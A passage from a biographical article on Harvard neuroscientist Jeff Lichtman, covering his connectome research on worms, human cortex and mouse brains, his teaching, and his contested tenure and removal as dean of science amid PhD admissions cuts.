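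Lichtman told Carroll that about 40 percent of the connections between pairs of cells varied from worm to worm. Most of these were weak, often consisting of a single synapse. The connections made of many synapses were present in every animal. As the worms grew, they mainly strengthened old connections and added new ones, so evidently not every nervous system matures through the large-scale loss of inputs that Lichtman had found in young rats and mice.

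The human sample came from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy. Her surgeons had removed a piece of healthy-looking cortex to reach damaged tissue beneath it. Schalek and others in Lichtman's laboratory cut the sample into 5,019 slices and imaged them, and Google's software traced the cells. Google's *A Browsable Petascale Reconstruction of the Human Cortex* (2021) announced the public release of the data three years before the paper on the sample appeared in *Science*.

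The piece was only 170 micrometers thick but wide enough to have a volume of about one cubic millimeter, roughly a millionth of a human brain. Shapson-Coe and colleagues counted about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses, and the images came to 1,400 terabytes. The software used to count synapses missed 11 percent of excitatory ones and 35 percent of inhibitory ones, but it also reported some that weren't there. Correcting for both kinds of error changed the total very little, to about 153 million.

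When an axon contacted another cell, it made just one synapse 96.5 percent of the time. It made four or more in less than 0.1 percent of cases. Yet 39 percent of the neurons with the most complete inputs had at least one axon that made seven or more synapses on them. In the most extreme case that the researchers checked by hand, an axon made 53 synapses on one neighbor. The automatic map included only 19 of them, so it probably understates how strong such connections are.

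Most of that axon's other contacts looked incidental, as if it had made a synapse or two on whatever it happened to pass. Peters' rule may therefore describe weak connections reasonably well but fail for strong ones. Lichtman has suggested that the strong ones store thoroughly learned responses, such as braking at a red light. The sample cannot confirm this, and the worms are a reason for caution, because they learn very little and their strongest connections are the same in every animal.

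The patient's epilepsy, or her medication, may also have altered the tissue. A few axons curl into tight whorls that nobody had described before, and Lichtman told Blanding that these might be related to the disease.

### The arithmetic of a whole mouse

A mouse brain has a volume of roughly 500 cubic millimeters. If it produced as much data per cubic millimeter as the human sample, the total would be about 670,000 terabytes. Lichtman's figure is a million terabytes, or one exabyte, and slices a third thinner would account for the difference.

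In 2025 Lichtman gave Blanding two estimates of imaging time with new 91-beam microscopes. Two microscopes, one at Harvard and one at Princeton, could image ten times the volume of the human sample in two years. Twenty-five could image a whole mouse brain in the same time. The estimates imply very different speeds per microscope.

| | Volume (cubic millimeters) | Microscopes | Years | Cubic millimeters per microscope per year |
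|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human sample, 61 beams | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| First estimate, 91 beams | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Second estimate, 91 beams | 500 | 25 | 2 | 10 |

The first estimate is roughly what 50% more beams should give. The second requires each microscope to run four times as fast as the first estimate implies. At the slower speed, 25 microscopes would take eight years, and finishing in two would require 100. The estimates don't agree as they stand, though Lichtman may have been allowing for further improvements or for a slow start with the first two machines.

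Correcting errors could be a bigger obstacle than imaging. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, and at the human sample's error rate, mapping them would require more than 50 billion corrections. The true number could be higher, because the edges of the human sample cut off many axons that would run their full length in a complete brain.

In late 2024 Lichtman told Carroll that a group of laboratories had five years of funding to build and test tools. He thought they could start on a whole mouse in about five years and finish the imaging about five years after that. On that schedule, the project is still in preparation in late 2026, and imaging would end around 2034. According to Manning's *Microscopic Brain Tissue Map Reveals Vast Neural Networks*, the first target is the hippocampal formation, a region important for memory. Early in 2026, Jain and Lichtman said that many laboratories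 were still working out how to obtain a full mouse connectome.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Some neuroscientists doubt that such a map would explain much. A wiring diagram shows which cells can signal to which, but not when they fire or how strongly they respond. It also omits the chemicals that can change how a whole circuit behaves. In a crab's stomach, a circuit of about 30 nerve cells with known connections produces different rhythms depending on which of these chemicals reach it. Biologists have had a map of the worm's wiring since 1986 but still can't explain all of its behavior.

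Josh Morgan and Lichtman replied in 2013 that connectomes have limits but would reveal essential features of circuits that researchers cannot learn about in any other way. The test of Peters' rule two years later is a good example, since it depended on seeing all the axons that touched a spine without connecting to it. Lichtman told Carroll that the map shows where information could flow but not how it flows. He and Jain now want to combine maps with recordings of activity and labels for particular molecules. Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues, including Jain, took a step toward this in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (2025). They enlarged brain tissue until a light microscope could trace its connections and show some of its molecules.

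The fruit fly offers better evidence than the worm that a map is useful. *Connectomes*, a recent review, describes a type of visual neuron called LT52 that was discovered in the fly's connectome. Researchers traced its inputs to sensors in the front legs and to cells that respond to moving objects, and found that it could inhibit the cells that steer the fly toward such objects. This suggested that LT52 keeps a fly from turning toward its own leg while it grooms. Recordings from living flies then showed that the neuron responds more to the fly's movement than to visual input, as that explanation would predict. Researchers could also test ideas from a mouse's map by recording from living mice, but they can't record from human cortex that has been fixed and sliced.

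## Honors, teaching, the deanship and his present position

Lichtman received his main honors before his laboratory had published a dense map of any piece of mammalian brain. In 2011 the National Institutes of Health gave him a Transformative Research award, which funds unusually risky projects that could change a field. In 2013 Harvard made him its first Santiago Ramón y Cajal Professor of Arts and Sciences. Cajal was the Spanish anatomist who argued in the late nineteenth century, from his drawings of stained brain tissue, that the nervous system consists of separate cells. In 2014 the National Academy of Sciences elected Lichtman a member.

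According to *New Divisional Dean of Science*, from Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences (FAS), Lichtman received an Arts and Sciences professorship, the faculty's highest academic honor, for his teaching as well as his research. He is also the Jeremy R. Knowles Professor of Molecular and Cellular Biology, a chair named after a chemist who led the FAS in the 1990s. Wikipedia dates his appointment to the chair to 2004, but that may only be the year he joined Harvard.

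### Teaching

His introductory course, Neuroscience 80, "The Neurobiology of Behavior," drew several hundred students a year. Robinson and Shah, writing in The Harvard Crimson, the student newspaper, thought he was better known for it than for his research. He also taught microscopy to undergraduates with the biologist Ethan Garner. With Rich Losick and Michael Greenberg he taught graduate students how to present their results, on the view that people can learn to explain complicated science clearly, just as they learn laboratory skills.

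By 2024 Lichtman was also director of undergraduate studies in neuroscience, head of his department's curriculum committee, and director of the Harvard Center for Biological Imaging. The center gives researchers at Harvard and elsewhere in Greater Boston access to advanced light microscopes.

### Dean of science

In April 2024 Hopi Hoekstra, a biologist in her first academic year as dean of Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, named Lichtman dean of science. The announcement came shortly before *Science* published his laboratory's map of human cortex. He took office on July 1, succeeding the physicist Christopher Stubbs, and gave up teaching Neuroscience 80. Manning quotes him in *Jeff Lichtman Named Dean of Science* as saying, "Obviously it is a great challenge, but I like hard work."

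The FAS has three divisions: science, social science, and arts and humanities. According to Harvard FAS's *David Johnston named Dean of Science*, the science division has more than 250 faculty members in ten departments, as well as 19 other units, including a natural history museum and a research forest. Its dean influences the division mainly through faculty hiring and money for graduate students, and needs the FAS's agreement for both.

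The dean of science decides which new professors to request, and the FAS decides how many to authorize. Gerstein and Mahajan (2026), in *Harvard Science Division Launches Five AI-Related Faculty Searches*, describe this process under Lichtman's successor during a hiring freeze. The new dean told department chairs that a request for about five positions would need a common intellectual theme and a connection to undergraduate teaching. He proposed artificial intelligence as the theme, and the FAS authorized 5.5 positions.

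Money for graduate students normally arrives as a single sum for the division, and the dean divides it among the programs. The FAS suspended that arrangement in the 2025–26 academic year, while it was cutting PhD admissions. That presumably left Lichtman with less control over admissions than a dean of science usually has, when he most wanted it.

### Genuinely hard problems

Lichtman's main idea for teaching as dean came from his worry that science courses mostly give students information they could find on their phones. "I wanted to come up with a program where ChatGPT would be useless," he told Blanding. He proposed building it around what he called genuinely hard problems, on which he thought scientists had made no progress despite their best efforts. His examples were dark matter, climate change and the physical causes of mental illness.

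In their first semester, students would take a class in which professors presented several of these problems. Each student would then choose a professor, who would suggest courses, books and papers to help the student work on a problem over the next four years. Lichtman joked that those who succeeded would get a Nobel Prize. He didn't expect many to succeed, but he thought the attempt would teach them something that their schooling had not. Most had got into Harvard by accomplishing things, and he wanted them to work on something they might fail at many times.

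"Useless" was an exaggeration, since a chatbot can help a student read about dark matter, though it can't supply an accepted answer to copy. It is less clear whether a first-year student can do much with a problem that specialists haven't solved. Lichtman thought beginners would be at less of a disadvantage than one might expect, because the specialists hadn't got it right either. His own start gives this some support, as he arrived in Purves's laboratory with no training in neurobiology and made his first discovery there as a student. But he had begun with a small question, about how many axons reach one cell, and a method that could answer it within months. Dark matter offers no such starting point, so much would have depended on professors finding smaller questions within the large ones.

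Blanding's article, published in fall 2025, describes the program as a plan. By then the FAS's leaders were giving much of their attention to a dispute over money, and Lichtman had only a few months left in the job.

### The dispute over PhD admissions

In April 2025 the federal government froze $2.7 billion of Harvard's funding. A science PhD usually takes five years or more, and federal grants to professors pay for much of that time. If the grants stop, the university has to find the money itself or let the students go. Admitting fewer students is one of the few ways to limit that risk in advance.

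On September 30 Hoekstra told the faculty that the FAS would admit PhD students "at significantly reduced levels" (Mao and Paulus, 2025, *Harvard FAS To ‘Significantly’ Reduce Graduate Program Admissions Amid Budget Tightening*). She gave no numbers then. In late October she announced cuts for the next two years of 75 percent in science, about 60 percent in arts and humanities and at least 50 percent in social science, according to a Crimson article excerpted on the UCLA Faculty Association's blog (2025). At one point she had proposed admitting no science PhD students (Gerstein, 2026, *FAS to Restore Ph.D. Admissions to 80 Percent of Historical Levels*).

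Many scientists objected that cuts on this scale threatened the future of research and teaching at Harvard, but some professors elsewhere in the FAS accepted the cuts. The economist Edward Glaeser was sad about them but glad that the FAS was moving toward "financial sustainability," and he thought the pain had to be shared.

The federal freeze only partly explains the size of the cuts, because the government had restored most of the money by October 15, before Hoekstra announced the percentages. Her other reason was the FAS's own deficit, which she and other FAS leaders put at $350 million, about a fifth of the annual budget. They called it structural, meaning it would persist after the grants returned. (A Crimson article from May 2026, excerpted in UCLA Faculty Association's *Will Harvard Continue to Lead the Charge?* (2026), gives $365 million.) Hoekstra (2025) wrote in *Updates on FAS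 Finances and Workforce Planning* that it was time for "lasting structural changes" rather than "short-term belt-tightening."

Lichtman argued for smaller cuts and for consulting more of the faculty, according to two unnamed people who spoke to the Crimson. The published accounts don't give the size of the cuts he wanted.

On November 19 Hoekstra reduced the science cut to 50 percent for the coming year and left the following year undecided. Harvard Magazine's *FAS Cuts Science Ph.D. Admissions By Half* quotes her reasons. The science departments had told her that graduate education was their highest priority and that their research depended on it, especially the research of younger, untenured professors. The return of the federal money had also "meaningfully changed" the situation, so she had asked a committee on research continuity to reconsider the numbers. She acknowledged that the new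 plan carried more financial risk, which an extra $250 million for research would help cover.

### How the deanship ended

On January 14, 2026, Hoekstra wrote to the science faculty that Lichtman had "stepped down" as dean. She gave no reason.

The Crimson published a different account on February 17, and the UCLA Faculty Association excerpted it four days later. Two people familiar with the matter said that Lichtman went to a meeting on January 12 expecting to discuss faculty hiring, and that Hoekstra handed him a letter removing him from the post. Four people said she had fired him. David Johnston, a geobiologist who worked in Lichtman's executive office, had already agreed to replace him temporarily. The Crimson reported that the removal followed months of friction over PhD admissions.

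All of these people were anonymous, but their account is specific about the day, the letter and the replacement, and Hoekstra has repeated her own version without adding to it. By October, Gerstein was writing, without attribution, that Hoekstra had "fired" Lichtman. Two of Hoekstra's letters also show a small difference. When she appointed Lichtman in 2024, she thanked Stubbs at length and praised him as "an outspoken advocate for the division," but her letter appointing Johnston, Harvard FAS's *New Dean of Science*, doesn't mention Lichtman. On balance, it is much more likely that she removed him than that he chose to go.

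Hoekstra's reason is less certain. She had given up the 75 percent cut by January, nearly two months earlier, so the number was no longer the immediate issue. But the size of the following year's class and how much say the faculty should have in such decisions were still unsettled, and either could have prolonged the quarrel. She may also have had reasons unrelated to admissions.

Hoekstra made Johnston's appointment permanent on May 26, 2026. That month she told the faculty that PhD admissions would rise again, and on September 30 she set them at 80 percent of their usual level in all three divisions for the coming year. To see the effect on the laboratories, suppose the science division normally admits 100 PhD students a year and each stays for five years, for a total of 500.

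| | First year's admissions | Second year's admissions | Students after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Plan of October 2025 | 25 | 25 | 350 |
| Revised levels | 50 | 80 | 430 |

The original plan would have cut the number of PhD students in the division by 30 percent, and the revised levels cut it by 14 percent. Sean Eddy, a professor in Lichtman's department, called the latest increase "basically good news."

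Hoekstra's retreat from the 75 percent cut does not by itself show that Lichtman had been right about the cuts. By the time she announced the 80 percent figure, donors had given $100 million for PhD fellowships, the FAS had taken in about $800 million in a fundraising year with a goal of $500 million, and it had eliminated 165 staff positions. She could not have counted on the gifts in fall 2025. The better-supported criticism is that she announced the 75 percent cut before hearing from the science departments how it would affect them, since what they told her was one of her own reasons for retreating from it. Lichtman, by the Crimson's account, had also been asking for consultation.

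### Back to the laboratory

Lichtman is no longer dean of science, but he remains at Harvard as the Knowles and Cajal professor. Some of the university's web pages still list him as dean.

He continues to work toward a wiring diagram of a whole mouse brain, partly for medical reasons. Lichtman suspects that some mental illnesses come from faulty wiring, which would help explain why the decades-long search for a responsible gene or set of genes has had disappointing results. Once he has mapped a normal mouse brain, he wants to map a mutant one and look for differences. Hoekstra's 2024 letter mentions comparisons between healthy brains and models of autism, schizophrenia and early-life stress.

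One normal mouse may not be enough for that. Even the genetically identical worms his laboratory helped map differed in many of their weaker connections. If mice vary as much, comparing two brains would reveal a vast number of differences, most unrelated to the mutation. Researchers would need maps of several normal mice to tell which differences matter, or have to focus on the strong connections, which the worms shared.
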